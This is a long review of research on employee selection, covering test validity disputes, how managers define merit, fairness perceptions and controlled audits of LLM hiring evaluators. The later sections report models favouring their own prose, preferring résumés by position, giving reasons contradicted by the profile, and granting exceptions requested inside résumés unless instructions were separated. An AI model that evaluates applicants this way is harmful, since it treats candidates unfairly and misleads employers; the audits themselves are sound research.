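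Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, argue that tests should be judged only against the part of a rating that concerns the worker. They estimate that this part is about a quarter of the variance and that most of the rest reflects the supervisor or chance. A test with a raw correlation of .30 would then explain 36% of the variance it could explain, instead of 9% of the total. Oh and Le reply that the usual figure for agreement between raters is .50 to .60, not .25, and that by this method a test with a correlation of .60 would explain an impossible 144%. Ozkum, in *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do*, also found in a simulation that the method greatly overstates the tests' predictive power.

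Validity also varies widely around the average from one setting to another. Sackett and colleagues describe the validity of structured interviews as .42 plus or minus .24. Some employers train their interviewers less well than others, and studies differ in what they count as performance. A cautious employer might prefer biodata, which are slightly less valid on average but more valid at the low end of their range.

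### The dispute over the new figures

Critics object mainly to leaving range restriction uncorrected when information about it is missing, as Oh, Le and Roth argue in a 2023 response in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that missing information doesn't show that there was no restriction. They cite evidence that staff scores have typically had only 70-odd per cent of the spread of applicants' scores on ability tests, compared with over 90 per cent on personality tests, so they think a single policy for every method is too crude. When the applicants' spread is unknown, they would estimate it from national data on applicants, reduced somewhat because applicants for the same job tend to be alike.

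They also quote a 1984 meta-analysis that found roughly equal correlations in studies of staff and studies of applicants. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, point out that the quoted sentence goes on to report lower correlations where the employer had used the test to hire. For ability tests, the correlation averaged .34 in studies of staff, .30 in studies of applicants where the employer ignored the scores, and .26 where the employer used them. One would expect this pattern if using a test to hire restricts the range of scores.

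Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran defended Hunter's analysis of the government studies. In *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, however, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) had already gone back to hundreds of the original reports and found less range restriction than Hunter did. Staff had 77% of the comparison group's spread, compared with Hunter's figure of 67%. Sackett and colleagues adjust the 77% to 86%.

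Newer data give even lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and put the validity of ability tests at .22. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods and also found a steep fall. They think this is because employers now use degrees as a filter, which has made the people who apply for any one job more alike in ability. Range restriction corrections based on recent applicants are minimal in about 75% of cases. If they are right, the old estimates may have been more accurate for their own time than they are for today.

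Several of the critics, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, continued the dispute in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, written with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025). They are right that an uncorrected figure is conservative and that nobody knows exactly how conservative. But Sackett and colleagues have the stronger case on the main question, because there is no reason to assume that a correction derived from one kind of study fits a very different kind. Both sides, however, are mostly arguing about how well tests predict supervisors' ratings of overall performance.

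### Valid for what?

Sackett and colleagues limit their conclusions to supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes note in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that ability tests predict how well people aim and fire a handgun better than they predict those ratings. Ability tests also strongly predict how well people learn in training. A police force that judges recruits by their training results, as in *Washington v. Davis*, therefore has more reason to use an ability test than a force that judges them by sergeants' ratings.

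What people can do also differs from what they usually do. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers carry out tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each correct step. Most soldiers presumably tried hard for those few minutes. A supervisor's rating covers months in which effort varies, so it should depend less on ability. Sackett and colleagues treat the choice between predicting best and usual performance as strategic. An employer confident in its training and leadership might select for best performance and rely on managers to bring it out.

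Psychologists recognised this dependence early. In their 1926 manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd listed output, promotion and length of service as possible measures of success, and wrote that the choice of tests would depend partly on which measure the investigator adopted. They also described an investigation that had to stop for lack of a sound measure. Austin and Villanova's *The Criterion Problem* (1992) traced the difficulty through 75 years of research and observed that several groups use performance measures for different purposes, including testing theories, managing staff and giving feedback.

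In his 1949 book, Thorndike called the ideal measure the "ultimate criterion", meaning the complete final goal of selecting or training people for a job. For a doctor, it might include the health of every patient over a whole career, the training of younger doctors and much else. Thorndike thought this criterion was almost always complex and hardly ever available, so researchers have to use substitutes and judge how relevant they are.

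A substitute measure of performance can leave out part of good performance or include something irrelevant to it. In a study of supermarket cashiers, scanning speed averaged over four weeks had a reliability of .95, far higher than that of any supervisor's rating. But speed leaves out whether a cashier is polite, honest or willing to help customers. Correlating a test with scanning speed can't show how much these omissions matter.

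S. Rains Wallace, who had studied the selection of life-insurance agents, attacked the search for one overall measure of success in "Criteria for What?" (1965). Researchers may be able to predict a measure that mixes many influences, but they learn little from doing so about why some people succeed. Wallace wanted them to choose measures that also help them understand the behaviour. A model that predicts which salespeople will still be employed after a year has this weakness, because people also stay when their manager likes them or they have no other offers.

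The psychometrician Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that values affect how people interpret a score, even before anyone uses it to make a decision. For example, changing a scale's labels from "flexibility" and "rigidity" to "confusion" and "consistency" changes the impression it gives of the people at each end. Validation therefore has to examine the test's correlations, what its labels imply, and the consequences of using it. Some psychometricians would exclude social consequences from the definition of validity, arguing that a thermometer measures temperature however people use the reading. That definition is reasonable, but an employer who adopts it still has to consider the consequences separately.

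Kevin Murphy's "Validity, Validation and Values" (2009) argues that employers want several things from their staff, so how well a set of hiring tests works depends on how much they value each. In an earlier simulation with Ann Shiarella, Murphy found that the validity of a combination of ability and personality tests could range from roughly .20 to .78, depending on the weights given to the tests and to the parts of performance. An employer can therefore change the measured validity of its tests considerably by changing these weights, even if the questions stay the same.

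### How managers weigh performance

In practice each supervisor often sets those weights privately. Maria Rotundo and Paul Sackett (2002) showed managers profiles of invented employees who differed in how well they did their core tasks, how much they helped colleagues and the organisation, and how much they misbehaved. The managers gave each employee an overall rating, and the researchers inferred each manager's weights from these ratings. One group of managers gave most weight to task work, another to misconduct, and the third gave large and equal weights to both. No group put helpfulness first, and the managers' demographic characteristics did not explain the differences.

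Real supervisors see more than a short profile, and they have favourites, so their weights may be messier than those in the experiment. Still, the experiment supports the Supreme Court's suspicion in *Albemarle* that supervisors asked for an overall judgment may each apply a different standard.

It also raises a doubt about the correction for unreliable ratings. Suppose two managers agree that a salesman sells brilliantly and is often absent without leave. One rates him highly and the other doesn't, because they care about different things. The standard correction treats their disagreement as error, although neither has made a mistake. Murphy and Richard DeShon argued in 2000 against using agreement between raters in this way, but Sackett and colleagues call this a minority position and describe the correction as close to a consensus. The correction is convenient for comparing tests, but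 it estimates how well a test predicts performance as judged by an average manager's values, which may not be those of any actual manager or of the firm.

These weights can affect which groups get hired. Keith Hattrup, Joanna Rock and Christine Scalia (1997) simulated hiring with a cognitive ability test and measures of personality, and varied how much the employer valued task work relative to contextual performance, such as helping others and persisting. When contextual performance counted for more, the best prediction relied less on the ability test and the employer hired more minority applicants.

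In an invented example, an ability test correlates .4 with task work and .1 with helpfulness, while a conscientiousness test correlates .2 and .3. The two tests are unrelated to each other. White applicants average 0.8 standard deviations higher than black applicants on ability, and the groups do equally well on conscientiousness. If the employer gives task work 80% of the weight and helpfulness 20%, the formula that best predicts performance weights ability over conscientiousness by about three to two. At a cut-off that 20 of every 100 white applicants pass, about 7 of every 100 black applicants pass. If the employer reverses the weights, the best formula favours conscientiousness by seven to four, and about 11 black applicants pass at a cut-off that 20 white applicants again pass. The employer fails the 80% rule in both cases, but changing how it defines good work raises the number of black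 applicants who pass by more than half, with the same tests and applicants.

Something similar may have happened across the economy. Sackett and colleagues report a suggestion that ability tests predict ratings less well than they used to because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and more work in teams. On this view, ratings now cover cooperation as well as the quantity and quality of output. Steel and Fariborzi attribute the fall to rising education, and both explanations could be true. If the change in work contributed, the tests' validity fell partly because employers' conception of merit changed.

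### Pareto-optimal weighting

An employer that has settled on a performance measure may still want both to predict it well and to hire from every group. In 2007 Wilfried De Corte, Filip Lievens and Sackett proposed a method for finding the Pareto-optimal weightings, which are those that no other weighting can beat on one aim without doing worse on the other.

This example uses the same two invented tests, but each now correlates .25 with the chosen performance measure. The last column compares pass rates at the cut-off that 20% of white applicants pass.

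| Weight on ability and conscientiousness | Validity | Black pass rate as share of white rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | .34 | 30% |
| 1 to 1 | .35 | 40% |
| 1 to 2 | .34 | 58% |
| 0 to 1 | .25 | 100% |

No employer with these two aims should choose two to one, because equal weights do better on both. The other three weightings are all Pareto-optimal. Moving from equal weights to one to two reduces validity very little and brings in many more black applicants, while dropping the ability test reduces validity much more. The calculation can't determine how much validity a given gain in diversity is worth. Weights tuned to one set of applicants also tend to do less well on the next, particularly when the first set was small.

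For decades psychologists believed that this trade-off was steep, because the ability test seemed to be both the best predictor and the one with the largest gap between black and white applicants. The revised estimates make it less steep. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods: ability tests, biodata, conscientiousness tests, structured interviews, integrity tests and situational judgment tests, which ask what a person would or should do in a described situation. Giving ability no weight reduced the validity of the combination from .66 to .46 on the old estimates, but only from .61 to .56 on the revised ones. Among combinations with the same number of methods, those with and without an ability test had almost identical average validity.

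In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues likewise conclude that leaving out ability tests generally lowers validity little or not at all and substantially reduces adverse impact. An employer that wants to meet the 80% rule still has to give up some validity, though less than psychologists used to think. Berry and colleagues therefore want the debate to shift to group differences in the other methods.

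This is good news for employers who want both, but validity here again means the prediction of supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate black employees, part of the validity that an employer appears to lose by increasing diversity is only lower agreement with those supervisors. The best weighting also depends on which groups an employer considers. Sackett and colleagues report only the gap between black and white applicants because it has the most data. Woods and Patterson (2024), in *A Critical Review of the Use of Cognitive Ability Testing for Selection*, are also concerned with applicants from low-income backgrounds, who could lose out under a weighting that looks optimal when an employer considers only race.

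### Attributes without a fixed meaning

All these methods assume that an employer can define an attribute such as communication skill and then measure it in each candidate. Evgeni Aizenberg, Matthew Dennis and Jeroen van den Hoven (2023) reject this assumption for many of the attributes that matter in hiring. In "Examining the Assumptions of AI Hiring Assessments", they argue that when an attribute's meaning is socially constructed and depends on context, candidates have no fixed amount of it for an algorithm to measure. A nurse may communicate well by sitting quietly with a frightened patient, but the same quietness would look like a failure to communicate in a sales interview. They think the candidate and the employer should negotiate what such an attribute means. They argue that an algorithmic score prevents this, and so takes away people's control over how they present their identity,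 experiences and ambitions.

A psychometrician can reply that measurement doesn't need a context-free attribute, because the questions can specify the context. Personality questionnaires that ask how people behave at work predict performance better than those that ask how they behave in general. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, validity rises from .21 to .25 for conscientiousness and from .09 to .23 for emotional stability. For conscientiousness, the variation in validity between settings also falls almost to zero. Aizenberg and colleagues are right that context matters, but psychologists accounted for it in these questionnaires and still produced useful scores.

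That reply is more convincing about prediction than about self-representation. The questionnaire's author chose the context, and a supervisor's rating determined which answers counted as good. Being scored gives candidates no way to argue that the employer has misunderstood good communication.

In an unstructured interview, a candidate can challenge the question, explain an unusual career or raise something the employer never thought to ask about, but such interviews have less than half the validity of structured ones. Some of that gap may exist because interviewers use the lack of structure to follow their own prejudices. An employer could keep much of the advantage of both by first discussing with nurses and patients what good communication means, and then asking every candidate the same questions about it.

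## Experiments and surveys on how people define merit

Agreeing on what good communication means before the interviews matters only if employers would otherwise apply different standards to different candidates. To test whether people do, psychologists have swapped strengths between male and female candidates and asked participants which strengths the job requires.

### Standards that follow the candidate

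In "Constructed Criteria" (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to judge applicants for the job of police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other was well educated, and the researchers varied whether each was a man or a woman. Participants rated education as more important to the job when the man had it than when the woman did, though they did not think the man tougher or better educated than a woman with the same file. Those who redefined the job in this way to suit the man also tended to consider themselves more objective. In a second experiment, about a professorship in women's studies, the bias favoured the woman.

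In six studies of hiring and college admissions, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found that people gave respectable reasons for choices they had made on other grounds, which is what the title means by casuistry. In one study, male students chose between a more educated and a more experienced candidate for a job at a construction company. When they did not know either candidate's gender, about three quarters chose the more educated one. When the more educated candidate was a woman, fewer than half chose her, and fewer participants said that education mattered most. In the admissions studies, the same behaviour helped black applicants. Participants tended to favour them and to give more importance to whichever qualification the black applicant had.

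These papers are more than twenty years old, and the police chief experiments were small. In 2020 Uhlmann and a larger team published a replication with many more participants and found nearly the opposite. Men slightly preferred the female candidate, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and women had no consistent preference. Overall, the candidate's gender did not affect which criteria participants endorsed. Participants who thought themselves highly objective still adjusted the criteria, but in the woman's favour. The team had asked 194 researchers to predict the results, and 184 expected men to favour the male candidate.

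Participants who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman, so some may have guessed the purpose and tried not to look sexist. Employers in a field audit can't do this, because they don't know the applications are fictitious. But *On the trajectory of discrimination*, which combined 85 audits covering 361,645 applications from 1976 to 2020, also found that discrimination against women had declined. In jobs that people associate with men, it had disappeared or slightly reversed after 2009. A well-known 2012 experiment found that science professors were biased against women applying to manage a laboratory, but three much larger replications found bias against men, according to *REVERSAL*, an account by one of the researchers involved.

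The police chief study is therefore no longer good evidence that evaluators redefine merit to favour men. There is better evidence that people sometimes adjust a standard to suit a candidate they already prefer, since researchers have seen this favour both men and women. How often it happens in real hiring is unclear, because audits record which applicants employers call back, not what employers say the job requires.

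Even if managers only occasionally choose a candidate first and a reason second, this matters for rubrics built from their explanations of past decisions. The rubric will list the reason as a criterion, and the evaluator will apply it to every candidate.

### Committing to criteria in advance

Uhlmann and Cohen also tested a remedy in another police chief experiment. Participants who decided how important each quality was before learning the applicant's gender showed no gender bias in their hiring judgments, whereas those who decided afterwards did. This suggests that the shifting standard helped cause the bias, because setting the criteria first should have made little difference if the bias had come only from a low opinion of women's abilities. The 2020 team repeated the first police chief experiment but not this one, so the evidence that committing to criteria in advance reduces hiring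 bias is still old and limited.

Better evidence comes from a different subject, childcare. Charles Ebersole (2019) showed people studies that compared day care with care at home, some of which assigned children at random while others statistically matched similar children. People tended to reject the method whose results contradicted their beliefs about childcare, but those who had to say which method was more valid before they saw any results did not. The experiment was large and tested the same process of choosing a standard before knowing whom or what it favours. It is uncertain whether hiring managers with a vacancy to fill would respond equally well.

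Committing to a criterion in advance also requires little of an employer, and it addresses Justice Kennedy's worry in *Ricci* about choosing a formula once everyone knows who wins under it. But a criterion chosen in advance can still be a bad one. Duke Power had its diploma rule in place long before the workers challenged it, and the rule had no proven connection to the work.

Committing rigidly to criteria can also stop an employer from learning. The recruiters who said they refine their criteria as they talk to candidates may be rationalising a preference, or they may have discovered something about the job. An employer can allow for both possibilities by letting recruiters change the specification if they record the reason and rescore every applicant under the new version. A recruiter who changes a criterion only because they like one applicant then has to accept how the change affects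 the other applicants' scores.

An AI evaluator makes it easier to commit to criteria in advance, since somebody can write the rubric before it processes any résumés. But the evaluator can still interpret a fixed phrase such as "strong communicator" differently from one applicant to the next. Researchers have tested language models for this with similar experiments.

### Telling managers to reward merit

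Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard tested whether reminding managers that only merit counts would keep standards steady. "The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations" (2010) reports their three experiments with 445 people at a business school, most of whom had worked as managers. Each participant played a manager at an invented company and divided $1,000 in bonuses among three employees. Two of the employees, Michael and Patricia, both scored 4 out of 5 for performance and had similar written comments, which the researchers swapped between them. The third employee had a lower score.

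Some participants read a list of company values that stressed merit, such as "raises and bonuses are based entirely on the performance of the employee". Others read a list that did not mention merit. All of them marked whether they agreed with each value.

| Experiment | Participants | Gap without merit values | Gap with merit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | $52 more for the woman | $46 more for the man |
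| Second | 115 | $47 more for the woman | $34 more for the man |
| Third | 101 | $2 more for the woman | $46 more for the man |

In the first two experiments, merit language reversed a gender gap, though people often summarise the results as merit language widening one. The comparison list in those experiments told managers that bonuses were at their discretion. Castilla and Benard suspected that this wording led participants to fear bias in the original performance scores and to compensate Patricia for it. When they removed that wording in the third experiment, Patricia's advantage disappeared.

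The third experiment is therefore the fairest test of merit language but the weakest statistically. Michael still did better under the merit values, but the difference between the two versions of the company was no longer statistically significant, since one at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. In the first experiment, the merit values affected bonuses much more than ratings for hiring, promotion and dismissal. The man's advantage under merit values appeared in all three experiments, which is some reason to take it seriously, but all three samples came from business schools in the north-eastern United States more than fifteen years ago.

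Castilla still defends the finding. *Why Putting the Merit in Meritocracy Isn't Easy* (Friedman, 2026) quotes him as saying that an emphasis on meritocracy gave managers "a false sense of fairness", so they questioned their own decisions less. The experiments did not test this explanation. It rested partly on a 2007 finding by Uhlmann and Cohen that people who had been thinking of themselves as objective discriminated more against women. The 2020 replication also covered that experiment, and men encouraged to feel objective rated the female candidate more favourably.

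The advice from this research is sound even if the paradox turns out to be weak. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Achieving Meritocracy in the Workplace* recommends setting clear criteria, monitoring the results, and giving a person or group the authority to keep the process fair. Castilla also told Friedman that managers often have different ideas of merit. The managers in Rotundo and Sackett's experiment similarly gave different weights to task work and misconduct. Telling all managers to reward merit does not resolve those differences, and telling an AI evaluator to judge "purely on merit" likewise does not settle which idea of merit it should use.

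### Ten points or six

A small detail of a specification can matter more than a statement of values. In "Scaling Down Inequality", Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik (2019) studied a large North American university that changed its student ratings of teachers from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. Men in the most male-dominated fields received clearly higher ratings than women on the ten-point scale, but the gap largely disappeared on the six-point scale.

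The university had not made the change as an experiment, so something else could have changed at the same time. Rivera and Tilcsik then ran a survey experiment in which all participants read the same lecture transcript, but the instructor's gender and the length of the scale varied at random. They again found a gender gap on the ten-point scale but not on the six-point one. They attribute this to people associating a perfect ten with brilliance, and brilliance with men. In their account, people associate a six out of six less with brilliance, so students give it to women more readily.

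In the earlier example of candidates A and B, a shorter scale changed how much mentoring counted. Rivera and Tilcsik found that the scale also changes how people judge the work itself. An employer that adjusted the weights for the shorter scale would correct the first problem but not the second.

The evidence comes from teaching ratings, and the effect at the university appeared only in the most male-dominated fields. It also does not show that a six-point scale is better. A shorter scale can hide real differences between good and outstanding teachers as well as imaginary ones, and telling which it hides would require a separate measure of good teaching. Still, few employers would see the length of a scale as a decision about merit, and many would leave it to the vendor.

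### Effort, luck and circumstances

All these experiments asked people to judge candidates or employees. Economists have studied the more general question of what people think justifies one person getting more than another. In "Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism" (2020), Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden recruited workers online to do small tasks and gave each pair's whole bonus to one worker, chosen for higher productivity in some pairs and by luck in others. Members of the public in the United States and Norway then decided whether to move money from that worker to the other. Their decisions affected what the workers received but not their own pay.

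The researchers distinguished three views of fairness. Egalitarians split the money equally however the inequality arose. Meritocrats let the more productive worker keep more but equalise differences due to luck. Libertarians accept both kinds of inequality. Meritocrats were common in both countries, but the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. Americans therefore accepted more inequality, although people in the two countries gave similar importance to the cost of redistribution.

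With Erik Sørensen, the same researchers extended the work to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Almost everywhere, people cared more about where an inequality came from than about what it would cost to reduce it. They disagreed more about whether rewarding merit is fair, and people in Western countries were the most likely to think it is. This disagreement should worry a vendor that sells one evaluator worldwide. However, dividing a bonus is different from filling a job. Someone who separates jobs from pay, as Daniels does, could be an egalitarian in these experiments and still want jobs filled strictly on merit.

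People who agree that effort deserves a reward must still decide how to treat workers who had unequal reasons to make an effort. "Shallow Meritocracy", by Peter Andre, reports an experiment in which Americans decided how much money each worker in a pair deserved. One worker had randomly received a high rate of pay per task and the other a low rate, and workers on the low rate tended to do less. Participants knew about the unequal rates but rewarded effort as if the rates had been the same.

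Andre found two reasons for this. Some participants thought people should get what their actual effort earns, whatever their circumstances. Others agreed that circumstances mattered but made no correction, because nobody could know how hard the disadvantaged worker would have tried if paid more. A recruiter faces the second problem with every résumé. She cannot know, for example, whether an applicant who spent her evenings waiting tables would have built an impressive portfolio if she had been richer.

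Mulligan makes equal opportunity a condition of desert and appeals in places to our shared concept of justice. Many of Andre's participants seem to have a different concept, or at least don't apply Mulligan's when the facts are uncertain. These results weaken any claim that Mulligan is only describing what everyone already believes, though they don't refute his view, since most people can be wrong about justice.

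Small chance differences can also have lasting effects. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two identical groups competing for college places over many generations. The college measures qualifications perfectly and admits the most qualified people first. Going to college makes people more likely to be highly qualified, and they pass this advantage on to the next generation. Chance alone pushes the groups apart temporarily, and the more college helps, the longer the gap takes to close. If members of the leading group also get even a slight extra boost, for example from better networks, the gap can become permanent.

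The model is deliberately simple and does not estimate how large such gaps are in any real country. But it shows that an evaluator could measure everyone's current merit without error and still keep rewarding one group's earlier luck. Each decision would look fair to someone who judged it the way most of Andre's participants judged the workers.

### Criteria that applicants find fair

Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, asked 575 full-time US workers to imagine looking for a job at a company that used a hiring algorithm. They randomly assigned each person a description of an algorithm with one of three fairness rules or with none. The first excluded characteristics such as age, gender and race from the data. The second, demographic parity, made the algorithm's predictions independent of those characteristics. The third, equal opportunity, required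 the algorithm to recognise suitable candidates at the same rate in every group.

Participants rated only the first algorithm, the one blind to personal characteristics, as fairer than the algorithm with no stated rule. They also thought better of a company that used it and were more eager to apply there. In earlier theoretical work, the researchers had ranked this rule last of the three for how well it signals a fair procedure. They point out that the rule often fails in practice because other data can reveal the same characteristics. An algorithm that never receives an applicant's gender can still penalise a career break that many more women than men have taken.

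Some people may prefer an algorithm that ignores race and gender because that rule is the easiest to understand. Others may object on principle to considering either, even to prevent a disadvantage. Explaining career breaks might change the first group's minds but would not necessarily change the second's. The popularity of such an algorithm does not affect how many women it wrongly rejects.

Surveys that Morse and colleagues review suggest that people judge accuracy and fairness separately. In a 2018 American survey by Aaron Smith, 54% of respondents thought that a program scoring people's finances would be effective at finding good customers, but only 32% thought it would be fair to the people it scored. Respondents' opinion of one algorithm was also a poor guide to their opinion of another. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to call the financial score fair (45%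 against 25%), but also more likely to call a similar score for parole decisions unfair (61% against 49%).

Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) proposed that people find it fairer to use a fact about someone if it is relevant to the decision and helps cause the outcome. By that standard, many people would object to rejecting sales applicants for using semicolons, even if semicolons predicted poor sales, because avoiding them would not make anyone a better salesperson. In Min Kyung Lee's 2018 experiment, people trusted algorithms and human managers equally with tasks that needed mechanical skills, but trusted the managers more with tasks that needed human skills. Language models have improved greatly since then, so opinions about what algorithms can judge may have changed more than opinions about which facts are relevant.

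People's own results also affect their answers. Wang and colleagues (2020) found that people thought an algorithm was fairer when it had judged them favourably. An employer that surveys only the people it hired will probably hear that its criteria are fair, so it should ask applicants before any of them knows their score.

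## Controlled tests of what AI evaluators reward

Applicants can judge whether criteria are fair only if they know what the criteria are. The employer's written list may not be enough, because an AI evaluator can weigh the listed qualities in ways nobody specified and reward qualities that are not on the list. Researchers can measure what the evaluator rewards by changing one detail of an application at a time and comparing the scores.

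### Recovering implicit weights

Real applications are a poor guide to an evaluator's implicit weights because good qualities tend to occur together. If the developers with the most experience also have the best client reviews, their scores don't show which of the two the evaluator rewarded. A full factorial design avoids this by creating artificial candidates with every combination of attributes, so that long experience appears equally often with good reviews and with none. A regression then finds the attribute weights whose sum for each candidate comes closest to the evaluator's scores.

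*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. The researchers created 10,800 profiles of web developers in France, which differed in experience, technical skills, daily rate, working arrangements, past employers, degree and reputation on the platform. Each profile's first name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The researchers paired every profile with 16 project briefs, making 172,800 pairs, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10. The prompt contained no criteria or weights. The model scored each pair three times and the researchers used the average, though the score changed between runs in only 2.48% of pairs.

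The table shows score differences from a baseline candidate who had a European man's name, a master's degree and a strong reputation, and who fully matched the brief.

| Change to the candidate | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief asks for | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Similar but not identical skills | −0.3 |
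| Prefers remote work when the client wants someone on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| More experience than the brief asks for | +0.07 |
| Female or Arabic name | About 0 |

The weights together account for 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved almost as if it were adding up points. A more flexible statistical method that lets attributes interact raised the figure only to 93%. Adding up the weights therefore reveals trade-offs that nobody wrote down. A developer with the wrong skills, a preference for working at home and a rate well off the client's target loses at most 1.8 points, and would still outscore one whose only mismatch with the brief is too little experience.

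The two largest penalties are surprising given what the clients asked for. The sample brief that Hoffmann and colleagues publish says only that five years of experience "is preferred", and it doesn't mention reputation on the platform. Both penalties may still be sensible, since clients do care about reviews. But a marketplace that wanted to help newcomers find their first project would choose a penalty smaller than 1.2 points, and nobody at Malt or among its clients chose that figure.

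The model also gave lower scores to developers who charged less than the client had offered. One explanation was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although every profile stated the developer's experience. A client who wanted a low price would not have learned from the score that the low rate had reduced it.

Names had almost no effect on average, but the model weighed some signals slightly differently across groups. It penalized men with Arabic names 0.071 points less than men with European names for having too little experience, and 0.068 points more for having no reputation. It penalized women more for a low rate and less for a high one. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applied "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups, which overstates their result. A difference of 0.071 is about 3% of the penalty for inexperience, and an experiment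 this large can detect differences so small that they matter only between nearly equal candidates.

Two follow-up tests are more concerning. When the model ranked three profiles instead of scoring them separately, skills came to count by far the most, experience and reputation counted less, and names and degrees counted somewhat more. When the researchers repeated the scoring test with writers of search-engine content, an occupation that is mostly female on the platform, women scored significantly lower than men.

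The study tested only one small, older model, with prompts in French. The model also had to estimate how likely a client was to hire each person, which is different from judging who would do the work best. A model that predicts clients will avoid newcomers may be right about clients and still judge developers poorly.

### Six ways of asking for a verdict

Roy and colleagues tested more systematically how the form of the question affects the verdict. For each of 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, they generated a résumé with evidence for every required qualification but none of the preferred ones. They removed evidence for up to three required qualifications, or added evidence for up to three preferred ones, which gave 15 versions per job and 210 résumés. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged them in six formats: shortlist or reject, a grade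 from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four.

Most of the differences in scores did not show up in the shortlist decisions. Removing three required qualifications from a résumé lowered Nemotron-3-Ultra's score out of 100 for all 14 jobs, but the model shortlisted the candidate less often for only two. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a backend engineer from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. An employer who asks only for a yes or no therefore lets the model decide whether the required qualifications are mandatory.

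Scores give more information, but they need a cut-off, and the same score means different things in different models. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's own shortlist was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that switched from MiniMax-M3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and kept a pass mark of 60 would go from being stricter than the model's own shortlist to being more lenient.

In side-by-side comparisons, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The models also favoured the last position when they ranked four candidates. A recruiter who gives a model applications in order of arrival may therefore favour people who applied late.

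Roy and colleagues also estimated how many points each qualification was worth. These are their figures for the backend engineer.

| Change to the résumé | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses web interfaces (required) | −1.7 | −5.5 | −3.8 | −10.7 |
| Loses automated testing (required) | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.7 | −3.7 |
| Loses databases (required) | −7.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −19.6 |
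| Gains Docker (preferred) | +2.1 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Gains a backend framework (preferred) | +3.1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| Gains caching (preferred) | +4.3 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.2 |

On average, the evaluators gave more weight to required qualifications than to preferred ones. GPT-OSS-120B gave them about five times as much weight, but MiniMax-M3 gave them only slightly more. With MiniMax-M3, a candidate who lacked a required skill, web interfaces, could more than make up for it by knowing about caching, which was only preferred. For a hospital operations manager job, Nemotron-3-Ultra deducted 0.3 points for missing evidence of quality and safety processes, which was required, but added 2.7 points for an optional certificate in process improvement.

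Roy and colleagues give no margins of error for some of the smaller figures, including the apparent bonus for dropping automated testing, so these may be noise. The larger differences are less likely to be. In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, the scores gave significantly different weights to qualifications that were all labeled "required".

The researchers also found that when the prompt spelled out permissions and separated the résumé from the instructions, models were much less likely to grant exceptions to people without the authority to request them.

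The procedure matters with more capable models too. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) gave 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They compared a single judgment with a two-agent procedure designed to reflect candidates' normal ability to present and defend their evidence. With GPT-5.5, the two-agent procedure raised the share of applications that advanced from 33.3% to 39.3%. It also rejected some applications that the single judgment had advanced, and no change to the single judgment's pass mark would have selected the same people. However, part of the difference was due to chance. In fresh runs, the applications that only the two-agent procedure had selected were less likely to succeed again than those both procedures had selected, clearly so with GPT-5.5.

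### Preferring text by the same model

Many applicants now use language models to write their applications, so an evaluator may reward a model's prose instead of the applicant's abilities. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had several models write their own versions, then judge the different versions. After controlling for content quality, the researchers found that most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, with a bias of 67% to 82% on the study's measure. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

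The evidence was mixed on whether models prefer their own text to other models' text, which is a separate question from whether they prefer machine-written text to human text. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those of other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference. These models are now outdated.

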